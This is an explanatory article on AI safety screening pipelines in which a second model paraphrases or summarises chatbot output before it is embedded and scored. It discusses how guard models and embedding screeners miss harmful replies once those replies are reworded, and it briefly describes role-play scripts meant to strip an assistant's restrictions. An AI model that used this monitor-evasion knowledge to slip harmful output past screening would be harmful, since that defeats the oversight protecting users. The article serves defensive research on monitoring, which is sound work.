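# Rewriting or summarising AI output with a second model before embedding it for safety screening

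## What it means to screen a rewritten version of an output

Companies that offer AI systems to the public check what those systems write for harmful content, such as instructions for making a weapon or messages meant to defraud someone. People can read only a small fraction of this text, so software does most of the safety screening. In the simplest arrangement, the software screens the text exactly as the AI system wrote it. In some pipelines, a second generative model, the *rewriter*, first turns the output into a paraphrase, a summary or a short record with fixed fields. An embedding model then converts the new text into a list of numbers, which the software uses for screening.

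The two best-documented working examples are closely related to this practice, but neither screens single chatbot replies. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that the AI company Anthropic uses to group summaries of whole conversations. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a similar tool for the individual actions of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating software.

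### The four stages

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for an email to a bank's customers, and the chatbot writes one in which the sender poses as the bank's security team and asks for passwords. The table shows that email at each stage of the pipeline.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | The user's request | Raw text: the output exactly as the model wrote it | A polite 200-word email with a link and a deadline |
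| Rewriter | The raw text, often with the request, and a standing instruction from the operator | Normalised text | "Wrote an email that impersonates a bank to collect passwords" |
| Embedding model | The normalised text | An embedding: hundreds or thousands of numbers | 0.021, −0.113, 0.008 and so on |
| Screener | The embedding | A score, a match to a known case, or a place in a cluster | A close match to a stored fraud case, which goes to a reviewer |

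Ideally, the rewriter produces the same text for any two outputs that mean the same thing. It should turn a chattier version of the email, or one in Portuguese, into nearly the same sentence, which then gets nearly the same embedding. How well this works depends on the instruction. Tamkin and colleagues point out that the question given to the summarising model determines what information the summaries contain, and so which conversations end up close together. Asking for the topic would put the fraudulent email next to honest bank correspondence, whereas asking what the assistant did, and for what purpose, would probably keep them apart.

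The rewriter removes variation in wording that would otherwise disturb the screening. Everything it drops along the way is invisible to the screener.

A rewrite can drop details that matter for safety screening. Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026) observe in *HaloGuard 2.0* that harmful and harmless answers about weapons, malware or drugs often share their topic and vocabulary, and differ in how specific and usable the instructions are. A one-line summary can easily lose that difference. The compression is often severe. Hodoscope's rewriter describes an action in about twenty words, though in one test an action and its result together averaged about 11,000 characters.

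### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and the model that computes it has learned to give similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026), a study of safety classifiers that run on embeddings, describes two common ways to combine these vectors into one. Models that process text strictly from left to right can use the vector of the last token, because it draws on everything before it. Models that process the whole text at once usually average the vectors of all tokens. A final step divides the result by its length, so that every embedding has length 1.

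Embeddings vary in length. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a filter for user prompts, uses a small model that produces 384 numbers per text. *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics* (2026), which classifies replies by their embeddings without any rewriter, uses models that produce between 1,024 and 4,096. The numbers carry information only through a text's position relative to other texts, so a person can't interpret any one of them alone.

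The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors **a** and **b** it is

cos(**a**, **b**) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖**a**‖ × ‖**b**‖)

where ‖**a**‖ is the length of **a**, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction).

In a two-dimensional example of cosine similarity, a stored fraud case has the vector (3, 4) and a new text has the vector (4, 3). Both have length 5, since 9 + 16 = 25. The sum of products is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, and 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so the two texts are very similar. A third text at (4, −3) gives 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0, which means it has no similarity to the fraud case by this measure. If the vectors are first scaled to length 1, no division is needed, and (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) give 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96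 directly. Scaling is useful in practice because a screener may have to compare each new text with a very large number of stored ones.

### From a number to a decision

A *threshold* is the value at which the screener starts to act. With a threshold of 0.90 in the example above, the text at (4, 3) counts as a match to the fraud case and the text at (4, −3) does not. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) describes a system that looks up earlier cases whose similarity to the new content is above a set threshold and becomes more cautious if any of them was high-risk.

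A match with a past case does not have to decide the verdict. In *AgentAuditor* (2025), by Luo, Dai and colleagues, a language model extracts the scenario, the type of risk and the agent's behaviour from a record of what an agent did. The system embeds these three descriptions and the raw record, then uses cosine similarity to find similar past cases. A language model then judges the new case, using the past cases as worked examples.

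Other screeners use a classifier trained on embeddings labelled safe or unsafe. It gives each output a score, and the screener flags outputs whose scores cross a threshold. Clustering needs no labels, because the software groups nearby embeddings and people look through the groups for anything suspicious. Since a group can contain innocent users, Anthropic takes no automatic enforcement action based on a Clio cluster alone.

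Two rates describe how well a screener works at a given threshold. *Recall* is the share of harmful items that it flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it flags. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude judge the safety of its own conversations right after each reply. Claude flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% is recall only if the stronger classifier's labels are treated as correct.

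Because harmful conversations are rare, even a 1% false-positive rate can make most flags false alarms. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 conversations are harmful. A screener with the rates above flags 78 of those 100 and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so about 93% of its flags are false alarms. Loosening the threshold to catch some of the other 22 adds more false alarms. A gain in recall therefore means little by itself, since loosening the threshold can also produce one. A rewriter is useful only if it raises recall at the same false-positive rate or lowers the false-positive rate at the same recall.

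### Practices that look similar

Rewriting turns up at other points in AI safety systems, and the names for it overlap.

In one version, a second model paraphrases the user's prompt before the main model answers it, so there is no output to screen yet. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) divides defences into input steps, which change what the model receives, and output steps, which check what it returned. The paper tests paraphrasing as one of the input steps. The paraphrase is meant to break up wording that an attacker has built to get round the main model's safety training.

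Another approach rewrites the reply that the user receives. *CR4T* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for teenagers that checks each reply, passes acceptable ones through unchanged, and rewrites unsafe replies and blunt refusals as more suitable guidance. Screening on normalised text reverses this order. The second model rewrites a copy of the output before it is checked for harm, and leaves the user's copy unchanged.

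The rewriter in CR4T has to remove harmful content, whereas a rewriter for screening has to keep it clearly visible. A model that tends to soften unpleasant material would therefore be a poor choice for screening, even if it writes well.

Another approach is direct judging, in which a model assesses the raw text without embedding a rewritten version. The usual tool is a *guard model*, a language model trained to label text safe or unsafe, though its verdict can change when only the wording does. The self-assessment that Zhang and colleagues describe is also direct judging. It includes a one-sentence explanation that could be mistaken for normalised text, but the model that writes it has read the whole conversation and also gives the verdict. In the four-stage pipeline, the rewriter gives no verdict and the screener never receives the whole conversation.

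A pipeline can also embed the original output without rewriting it, as the DMD-based classifier does. Comparing pipelines with and without the rewriter is the natural way to test whether rewriting helps, because everything else can stay the same.

### What the pipeline screens, and when

Even when the pipeline screens a single reply, the rewriter usually needs the user's request as well. Lenin and colleagues note that whether a reply that begins by offering "the recipe" is harmless depends on what the user wanted a recipe for. If the normalised text leaves out the request, it can be identical for harmless and harmful requests.

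The unit being rewritten may also be a whole conversation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that a single message may seem harmless while the pattern across a long conversation, or across several, is more worrying. For some risks, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together to find accounts whose behaviour looks like a violation only in aggregate, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). A longer text gives the rewriter more context but also more to leave out, and it could easily omit one bad passage in a long and otherwise dull conversation.

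For agents, the unit screened can be a single action, such as a command the agent runs on a computer. The text of an action is often full of file names and program output, which is a reason to rewrite it before embedding it. But screening each action separately can miss a harmful plan whose steps each look routine.

Screening can block an output before delivery or review it afterwards. Chatbots commonly show a reply as the model writes it, so a check on the finished reply may come too late to keep harmful text off the screen. Holding the reply back until the check is complete prevents this but makes the user wait. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) notes that the mainstream open guard models assess a reply only once it is complete, and presents a streaming version that labels each token as it appears. Lenin and colleagues' guard also works token by token. At each token, it estimates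 the probability that the reply so far is unsafe, and it raises an alarm when one token reaches 0.975 or two in a row reach 0.70. The application can then cut the reply off, replace the rest of it, or let it finish and send it to review.

A rewriter is hard to fit into that scheme because it needs enough text to summarise and would have to start again as each new sentence arrived. An operator who wants to block replies based on normalised text therefore has to hold each reply back until the rewriter, the embedding model and the screener have all run.

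Rewriting an output before screening it is easier to do in later review than in real time. Later review cannot undo what the user has already read, but it can lead to a warning, a closed account or a better classifier. It also allows slower and stronger methods. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) states that monitoring classifiers can outperform real-time ones because they are not subject to the same limits on delay and computing power. Anthropic divides its own tools in this way, using classifiers in real time, where they can steer or stop a reply, and topic clusters and summaries in ongoing monitoring.

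With agents, the timing of screening also affects what information the rewriter has. Hodoscope's rewriter receives each action together with its result and is instructed to record failed actions as failures. A version that blocked actions before they ran would have to summarise them without their results.

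## Why rewording changes a safety score, and what rewriting can repair

A rewriter is useful only if differences in wording cause screening errors. The clearest measurements of such errors come from guard models, which score the raw text directly. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, describe a guard model that scores replies from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). It gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." a score of 0.41. With the cut-off at 0.5, the guard classifies the second refusal as unsafe, although both are harmless. The two sentences are not perfect paraphrases, since only the second contains the word "unsafe", which may have lowered its score.

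### Guard models under paraphrase

To find out how common such changes are, Pinneri and Louizos built sets of replies that mean the same thing. They took prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting implicit hate speech, and had Qwen 1.5 4B, a small open language model, reply to them. The model then rephrased each reply under an instruction to keep its meaning and tone, compared each paraphrase with the original, and discarded those it did not judge equivalent. The researchers also used two smaller sets that people had written and checked, one of refusals and one of expressions of agreement.

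They ran six guard models on these sets and measured the *label flip rate*, the share of original replies with at least one paraphrase that received the opposite label. The table splits this rate by the guard's score for the original reply.

| Guard model (parameters) | Clearly unsafe (0–0.25) | Ambiguous (0.25–0.75) | Clearly safe (0.75–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard v3 (8 billion) | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
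| Llama Guard v3 (1 billion) | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian v3.1 (8 billion) | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian v3.1 (2 billion) | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion) | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma (2 billion) | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

Replies that a guard scored as clearly safe almost never flipped when reworded. Those it scored as clearly unsafe flipped in 36% to 75% of cases. This direction is more dangerous because the guard catches a harmful reply in one wording and passes it in another. A reply counts as flipped if any of its paraphrases flips, so the share of individual paraphrases that flip can be much lower. For example, if each reply had ten paraphrases, each with an independent 7% chance of flipping, about half of the replies would show at least one flip.

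Rewording the human-written refusals usually changed their scores little but occasionally changed them a lot. Llama Guard 8B gave every refusal an average score above 0.95 across the prompts, yet 12 of the 19 rewordings differed from the original refusal by more than 0.9 on at least one prompt.

Some of the flips in the automatic sets are probably correct responses to a change in meaning. Pinneri and Louizos report over 90% precision for their paraphrase filter, but their appendix shows this holds only at a strict setting that finds 6.5% of true paraphrases. At the threshold they describe as operational, human raters judged 64% of the accepted pairs equivalent. One of their examples pairs "Don't let anyone in" (0.21) with "Prevent any unauthorized access" (0.90), which are different instructions.

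*Know Thy Judge* (2025) avoids most of this problem. It had a model restyle replies as bullet points, news or stories, and had people label the new versions. Their labels matched the original labels 99% to 100% of the time, but the error rates of automatic safety judges still changed. Bullet points improved the judges' verdicts and storytelling made them worse. The effect is therefore real, though its size in the Pinneri and Louizos study is uncertain. It also varies between newer guards. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found one that hardly reacts to changes of tone and another that still does.

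### Training a guard to score consistently

Pinneri and Louizos also tried to repair the guards. For each set of paraphrases they computed one target score, p̂, and then trained the guard to move all its scores p₁, …, pₙ towards it by minimising the average distance

(1/n) × (|p₁ − p̂| + … + |pₙ − p̂|)

The method needs no human labels because the target comes from the guard's own scores. The choice of target therefore matters a great deal, since a poor one can make the guard consistently wrong.

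Suppose a guard scores five wordings of a harmful reply 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.95 and 0.98, where higher means safer. It catches the first three. The mean is 0.51, just on the safe side, so training towards the mean would teach the guard to pass all five. The median is 0.30, which correctly marks the reply as harmful. But if the guard had missed three of the wordings, the median would also have been on the safe side.

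The experiments showed the same weakness. Training towards the mean often gave the lowest flip rates, but only by pushing scores upwards, and some guards no longer rated any reply as clearly unsafe. It also lowered accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark with human safety labels, by 0.7% for the larger guards and 1.3% for the smaller ones, compared with 0.6% and 1.5% for training towards the median.

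Pinneri and Louizos propose choosing the target based on how the scores are distributed. Their method converts each score p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and checks for a long tail on either side. If a few wordings score much higher than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, which is 0.20 in the invented example. If a few score much lower, it is the 75th percentile, and if the scores are roughly symmetric, it is the 40th. With this rule, accuracy rose by 2.4% to 2.8% in relative terms.

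Training cut the average flip rate across the three score ranges from 36% to 15%. This overstates the improvement, because training also moves replies from one range to another. The appendix gives flip rates for replies on either side of the 0.5 cut-off, which this movement affects less. Averaged over the six guards, the flip rate for replies labelled unsafe, meaning the share with at least one paraphrase that the same guard labelled safe, fell from 68% to 45%. The flip rate for replies labelled safe rose from 1.6% to 2.6%.

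Unusual styles remained difficult too. Pinneri and Louizos tested the guards on replies rewritten in styles absent from the training, such as legalese and pirate talk. Flips fell among clearly unsafe replies for all six guards but rose among clearly safe replies for three.

### How far paraphrase moves an embedding

A screener that works on embeddings has a similar problem, because paraphrasing a text changes its embedding. *PTEB* (Frank and Afli, 2025) used a language model to paraphrase the texts in standard tests of embedding models. Across seven English tasks, the scores of five embedding models fell by an average of 2.7 points out of 100. The largest fall, 5.8 points, was in classifying bank customers' questions by what the customers wanted. Frank and Afli suspect that classification depends on keywords that paraphrasing removes.

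A bigger embedding model did not reduce the effect of paraphrasing. Within one model family, paraphrasing lowered scores on sentence similarity tests by 4.2 points for the smallest version and 5.0 for the largest. Text length may matter more than model size. The mean score did not fall on the one similarity dataset with long texts, which averaged 461 words, so rewording may affect long chatbot replies less than it affects short messages.

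Wording can even affect an embedding more than meaning does. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) compared faithful restatements of 20 instructions and claims with edits that reversed their meaning, using nine embedding set-ups. In all 180 comparisons, the restatement moved the embedding further than the reversal did, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. In a separate test, an instruction to withhold a study drug from patients with chest tightness had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with an instruction to administer it.

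Word overlap explains most of the effect, since reversing a statement's meaning may change only one word, while restating it changes nearly all of them. When Frias compared pairs with similar overlap, the effect disappeared or changed direction. The texts were few and came from one project, but the result suggests how rewriting could help. A rewriter that puts every output into the same short form reduces differences in wording, so differences in meaning should account for more of the distance between embeddings.

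Character names can also distort similarity scores. *What is in a name?* (2025) reports that, for one OpenAI embedding model, two stories with similar plots but different character names had a cosine similarity of 0.755, while two with different plots but the same character name had 0.826. The proposed remedy is to anonymise texts before embedding them, which is a simple form of rewriting.

How much style a generative rewriter removes depends on the model and the instruction. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), models that rewrote personal narratives pulled them towards a common style, which is what a screening pipeline needs. Claude and Gemini did so more strongly than GPT-5.4. The rewriter also leaves traces of its own. In *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026), three models retold accounts of the same bus journey in the styles of Proust and two other authors,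 and the embeddings carried both the imitated styles and patterns specific to the rewriting models. A neutral summary would presumably carry less style, but an operator who replaces the rewriter should still expect the embeddings to shift and retest the screener.

Cosine values depend on the embedding model and the kind of text, so none of these results gives a universal figure for how similar two paraphrases should be. In *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025), mathematical statements and their paraphrases had similarities of roughly 0.62 to 0.78. In *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026), summaries that shared very few words with the reference summaries scored above 0.99. A threshold of 0.90 would reject any mathematical pair in that range but accept the summaries.

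### The condition for harmless rewording

Let x be a raw text, g the rewriter, e the embedding model and h the screener. The pipeline's verdict is then h(e(g(x))). If x′ is a paraphrase of x, the rewording is harmless when

h(e(g(x))) = h(e(g(x′)))

that is, when both embeddings fall on the same side of the screener's boundary. The two normalised texts do not have to be identical. They only have to be close enough together, and what counts as close enough depends on how far the text lies from the boundary.

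For a simple screener this distance is easy to state. Suppose h is a linear classifier that flags an embedding **v** when **w** · **v** > b, where **w** is a fixed vector of length 1. The distance from e(g(x)) to the boundary is m = |**w** · e(g(x)) − b|. A paraphrase cannot change the verdict if its embedding lies less than m away. When all embeddings have length 1, the distance between two of them follows from their cosine similarity:

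distance = √(2 − 2 × cosine)

If rewriting raises the cosine similarity of two versions from 0.90 to 0.99, the distance between their embeddings falls from 0.45 to 0.14. The verdict can then change only when the embedding lies within 0.14 of the boundary, instead of 0.45. Even within that range it may not change, because the paraphrase may move the embedding away from the boundary or parallel to it.

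A useful rewriter must be consistent and also keep harmful and harmless outputs on different sides of the screener's boundary. A rewriter that turned every output into "The assistant answered a question" would be perfectly consistent, but the screener could not distinguish harmful outputs from harmless ones. Guards trained towards the mean score had some of the same problem, since they became more consistent partly by classifying more replies as safe.

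Changing g is only one way to meet the condition. Pinneri and Louizos retrained a model that does the screener's job, and e can also be retrained. *Focus On Facts* (2026) describes an embedding model trained to place a text closer to a rewording that keeps its facts than to a version with a changed fact.

### Why rewriting cannot add information about harm

Let Y stand for whether an output is harmful, and X for the raw text. The *mutual information* I(Y; X) measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. A result from information theory called the *data processing inequality* limits what any rewriter can achieve:

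I(Y; g(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

The normalised text can't contain more information about harm than the raw text, and it can easily contain less, for instance when a harmful and a harmless output get the same summary.

The inequality compares g(X) with everything the rewriter reads, so if the rewriter receives the user's request along with the reply, X must include both. A pipeline that gives the rewriter the request may well outperform a screener that sees only the reply, but the extra context alone could explain the gain.

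Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove a matching result for classification errors: the best possible classifier for processed data makes at least as many errors as the best possible classifier for the original data. Any rule for classifying the normalised text g(x) can also be used on the raw text x by applying g first, so the best rule for raw text must do at least as well.

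Real screeners, however, fall short of the best possible one because they learn from a limited number of examples. Turgeman and Tirer prove that processing can help in that case. They study two classes of points in a space with d dimensions. The classifier estimates the centre of each class from N training examples and assigns a new point to the nearer centre. Before classification, a processing step reduces the d dimensions to k while preserving the distance between the class centres.

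By their formula, if d = 1,000, k = 100 and the centres of the two classes are four standard deviations apart, processing reduces the error rate from about 9.2% to about 3.0% with 100 training examples per class. The best possible classifier would have an error rate of 2.3%. With 10,000 examples per class, the error rate is about 2.3% with or without processing. Processing helps because the classifier has fewer irrelevant dimensions to estimate, and more training data gradually gives the same benefit.

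A rewriter may help a screener in the same way, by removing variation that the screener would otherwise need many examples to learn to ignore. But the processing in the proof is guaranteed to keep all of the separation between the classes, while a language model's summary may lose some of it.

Rewriting can also help when a trained classifier is given data unlike its training data, since making the new data resemble the old should improve its results. Turgeman and Tirer mention this case only to set it aside as obvious, but it is probably the more important one in safety screening. A screener trained on plainly worded harmful replies may do badly on the same content in verse, and a rewriter that turns the verse back into plain prose gives it text more like its training data.

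### The rewriter's own knowledge

A rewriter can help a screener by using information that the screener lacks. Suppose a reply refers to a drug only by a recent street name. A small embedding model may place the reply near texts about sweets, whereas a large language model may replace the street name with the ordinary word for the drug. The screener then catches a reply it would have missed, so the rewriter may seem to have got round the inequality.

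This does not violate the data processing inequality. Mutual information measures what a reader with unlimited ability to interpret the text could learn from it, and such a reader could already link the street name to the drug. The rewriter makes that information easier to use without adding any.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) define this difference precisely in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They fix a set V of prediction methods that an observer can use. The *usable information* that X holds about Y is how much X improves the best predictions of Y that the observer can make with methods in V. Their main example is an encrypted message. In Shannon's sense, the message holds as much information as the decrypted text, since unlimited computation could recover one from the other. But it holds almost no usable information for an observer who can read ordinary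 language and cannot break the code, so decrypting it creates usable information for that observer.

A rewriter can therefore increase usable information by decoding slang, translating a rare language or spelling out an abbreviation. The gain depends on how much better the rewriter interprets such text than the rest of the pipeline does. If the embedding model already handles the slang well, the rewriter adds little. A rewriter can also mistake an innocent phrase for slang and cause a false alarm.

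A rewriter that searches the web draws on information from outside X, so the inequality applies to the raw text and the search results together. The normalised text may therefore contain more information about harm than the raw text alone.

### A break-even example

Whether rewriting helps overall depends on how often harmful outputs arrive in wording that the screener handles badly. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a screener that works on raw text has a recall of 90% for harmful outputs in ordinary wording and 60% for reworded ones. In the alternative pipeline, the rewriter preserves the harmful content 96% of the time, whatever the original wording. The screener catches 88% of the harmful outputs that survive this step and none of the others. Recall with rewriting is then

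0.96 × 0.88 = 0.845, or about 84.5%

Let r be the share of harmful outputs that are reworded. Recall on raw text is 0.90 × (1 − r) + 0.60 × r = 0.90 − 0.30r. The two pipelines have equal recall when 0.90 − 0.30r = 0.845, or r ≈ 0.18.

| Share of harmful outputs reworded | Recall on raw text | Recall with rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% | 84.5% |
| 10% | 87.0% | 84.5% |
| 18% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
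| 30% | 81.0% | 84.5% |
| 50% | 75.0% | 84.5% |

Rewriting has higher recall when more than about 18% of harmful outputs are reworded. Below that share, it loses more recall on ordinary wording than it gains on reworded outputs. The comparison is fair only if both pipelines have the same false-positive rate.

The break-even point depends heavily on how reliably the rewriter preserves harmful content. If it does so 99% of the time, rewriting has higher recall than screening the raw text once about 10% of outputs are reworded. If it does so 90% of the time, that share has to exceed 36%. Below about 68%, rewriting never has higher recall, because it catches less than the 60% that the raw screener catches even on reworded text.

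The example also assumes the rewriter removes the effect of wording completely. If recall with rewriting were 80% on reworded outputs and 84.5% on ordinary ones, the break-even share would rise to about 22%. An operator can estimate most of these quantities from labelled test cases. The share of reworded outputs is harder to estimate, because the cases the current screener misses are the least likely to be in its records. Label flip rates measure how often at least one paraphrase in a set changes the verdict, not how often such paraphrases occur in real use, so they can't provide this share.

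### Variation that the rewriter adds

Language models usually choose each token at random, with more likely tokens chosen more often. A rewriter that works this way can produce a different normalised text each time it processes the same output. The embedding then differs between runs, which may change the safety verdict.

Suppose the rewriter mentions the request for passwords in nine out of ten runs on the fraudulent bank email from the previous section. If the screener flags the email only when the summary mentions passwords, two independent runs on the same raw text will disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%.

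The spread of scores within a group of paraphrases therefore has two parts. If s is the screener's score,

Var(s) = Var(E[s | x]) + E[Var(s | x)]

The term Var(E[s | x]) is the variation between wordings, after averaging over many runs for each wording. The term E[Var(s | x)] is the average variation between runs on the same wording. A screener that gives a fixed score to each raw text has only variation between wordings. Adding a rewriter should reduce this variation, but the rewriter's random sampling adds variation between runs, so scores become steadier overall only if the reduction is larger than the addition.

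Frank and Afli repeated their paraphrasing with six random seeds, which gives a rough estimate of run-to-run variation. The standard deviation of the overall score was about 0.4 points on the banking questions and reached 2.2 points for one embedding model on a set of biomedical sentences. These scores are averages over whole datasets, where changes in individual texts largely cancel out, so the verdict on a single output could vary much more.

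An operator can reduce the randomness by setting the model's *temperature* to zero, so that it always picks the most likely token. Results can still vary in practice. Zhou and colleagues found that when one safety judge scored replies three times at that setting, its verdicts were inconsistent on 4.8% of them. Even a perfectly repeatable rewriter can produce different summaries for two paraphrases, so repeatability alone does not meet the condition for harmless rewording.

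Another option is to run the rewriter several times and average the embeddings, as *GenEOL* (2024) does with generated versions of a sentence. *Natural Language Decompositions of Implicit Content Enable Better Text Representations* (2023) reports that combining a sentence's own embedding with the average for three paraphrases improved similarity scores in all but one case. Averaging m independent runs divides the run-to-run variance of the embedding by m but requires m times as many rewriting calls. It can also hide a warning that appears in only some of the summaries. If two of three summaries leave out the request for passwords, the averaged embedding may lie close to ordinary bank correspondence, even though the third describes the fraud correctly.

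## What the rewriter is told to keep and to discard

The operator's instruction to the rewriter mostly determines whether a summary of the fraudulent bank email mentions passwords, though it also depends partly on chance. Operators can ask for roughly five kinds of output: a close paraphrase, a restatement in plain words or one common language, a short summary, the answer to one fixed question (a *facet*), or a record with fixed fields.

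### One reply under five instructions

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to take a painkiller for back pain. The chatbot writes a friendly 150-word reply that recommends 4,000 mg a day, in four doses with food. This is ten times the highest safe dose of this invented medicine, which is 400 mg a day. The table compares the first reply's normalised text with that of a second reply, which differs only in recommending 400 mg.

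| Instruction | Normalised text of the dangerous reply | Normalised text of the safe reply |
|---|---|---|
| Close paraphrase | "For your back, have 1,000 mg with a meal four times daily, 4,000 mg in all, and drink plenty of water." | The same apart from the numbers |
| Plain words | "Take 4,000 mg of the painkiller each day. Split it into four parts. Eat something each time." | The same apart from the number |
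| Short summary | "Explains how to take a medicine." | Identical |
| Facet: what task was the assistant asked to do? | "Explain how to take a painkiller for back pain." | Identical |
| Record | Medicine: painkiller. Purpose: back pain. Quantity: 4,000 mg a day. Compared with safe maximum: ten times higher. | The last two fields differ |

A close paraphrase removes odd phrasing, misspellings and some of the tone. It mostly keeps the length, order and level of detail, so a lot of variation remains. Keeping the detail makes it suitable for harms that depend on it, such as instructions for making a weapon. But it destroys the exact wording, which matters when the harm lies in the wording itself, as in working malicious code or a phrase that only members of an extremist group recognise.

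Negations are probably the riskiest thing to paraphrase. *PSF-Med* (2026) tested models that answer questions about medical images. Rewording a negation in the question flipped the answer in 39.4% of cases, compared with 7.7% for swapping individual words. An operator can reduce this risk by telling the rewriter to leave negations unchanged.

Restating outputs in plain words removes jargon, slang and verse, and putting them all in one language removes the differences between languages. Even a standard abbreviation can distort an embedding. According to *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), "Renal cell carcinoma" and its abbreviation "RCC" have a cosine similarity of only 0.25 in the embedding model that Clio uses. Writing out the abbreviation would fix this.

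Translation seems to preserve topics well. Clio's rewriter always answers in English, and when Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on invented, harmless conversations in 15 languages, it recovered the right topic in 92.7% (Georgian) to 95.4% (English) of cases. But plain words lose tone and connotation. A slur may become a neutral name for a group, and a veiled threat may become a friendly remark. The instruction to use plain words therefore suits screening for fraud or drug sales better than screening for harassment and hate speech.

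A short summary keeps little beyond the main activity. That is enough for harms that are obvious from the activity itself, such as mass-producing spam, but it loses quantities, conditions and anything that takes up only a small part of the text. The dangerous and safe replies in the table have the same summary, so a screener that sees only the summary cannot tell them apart. Telling the rewriter to mention anything dangerous would help only if it detected the overdose.

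A facet keeps only the answer to its question, so it can make normalised texts very consistent. The answer to the task question in the table omits the danger, but asking "What could happen to someone who followed this advice?" could produce the answer "An overdose". Facets suit harms where the operator can name the one property that separates harmful outputs from harmless ones.

To produce a record, the rewriter answers several questions in a fixed order. If it has to write "unknown" where it finds no answer, the record also shows what information is missing. A record leaves out anything that has no field, so it works well for harms whose critical details are known in advance, such as dangerous medical advice, and badly for harms that nobody foresaw.

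### Why a record can still lose the dose

Even if the normalised text keeps the quantity, the embedding model may lose it. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 embedding models questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, each with two answers that differed only in the number, such as 20% and 5%. The models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With four-digit integers they did no better than guessing. Spelling numbers out in words helped slightly.

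A field comparing the quantity with the safe maximum is therefore more useful than one giving the quantity, especially if the rewriter writes "dangerous overdose" instead of "ten times higher". This requires a rewriter that can identify the safe maximum. Alternatively, ordinary software can read the quantity from the record and look up the limit, without embedding anything.

Negations cause similar trouble. In the embedding model that Clio uses, "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" have a cosine similarity of 0.87. A model trained on medical text handled "RCC" much better but scored this pair even higher, at 0.96. A field should therefore use clearly different words for different answers, such as "overdose" and "normal dose" rather than "safe" and "not safe".

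Embedding the whole record as one text also leaves the importance of each field to the embedding model. *QureRadEmbed* (2026), which deals with radiology reports, points out that general-purpose training does not specify how much a mismatch in side, severity or measurement should matter. One remedy is to embed each field separately and compute a weighted similarity,

S = w₁ × cos₁ + w₂ × cos₂ + … + wₙ × cosₙ

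where cosᵢ is the similarity of field i in the two records and the weights add up to 1. Suppose two records have five fields, four of them identical, and the similarity of the dose field is 0.5. With equal weights, S = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90, which would count as a match at the threshold of 0.90 used earlier. If the dose field has half of the total weight, S = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which would not.

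The vector can also be built without an embedding model. In one experiment, *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (2024) used the answers to 100 yes/no questions as the vector's entries. These general vectors did not separate the classes in four text collections particularly well, so GPT-4 picked out the questions relevant to each collection.

The choice of which questions to keep affects how similar two replies appear. Suppose yes counts as 1 and no as 0, and two replies share 30 yes answers, but only one of them also gets a yes for "Does the reply recommend more than the safe dose?" Their cosine similarity is 30 / √(30 × 31) = 0.98. If the operator keeps the dose question but only three of the shared yes answers, the similarity falls to 3 / √(3 × 4) = 0.87.

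### How the question arranges the embedding space

The question given to the rewriter affects which texts lie close together. Tamkin and colleagues illustrate this by contrasting a question about a conversation's overall topic with one about the user's prompting style.

Three invented conversations show how the question given to the rewriter affects which conversations are embedded close together. In the first, a user asks for help with a tax return. In the second, a user pastes in a long script that tells the assistant to play a character without rules, then asks for the same help. In the third, a user pastes in the same script and asks for malware. If the rewriter is asked about topic, the two tax conversations end up close together and the malware request far away. If it is asked about prompting style, the two scripted conversations end up close together, because both answers describe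 an attempt to remove the assistant's restrictions.

The topic question is better for finding harmful subjects, while the style question is better for finding attempts to bypass safety training on any subject. An operator can use both because Clio extracts several facets from each conversation.

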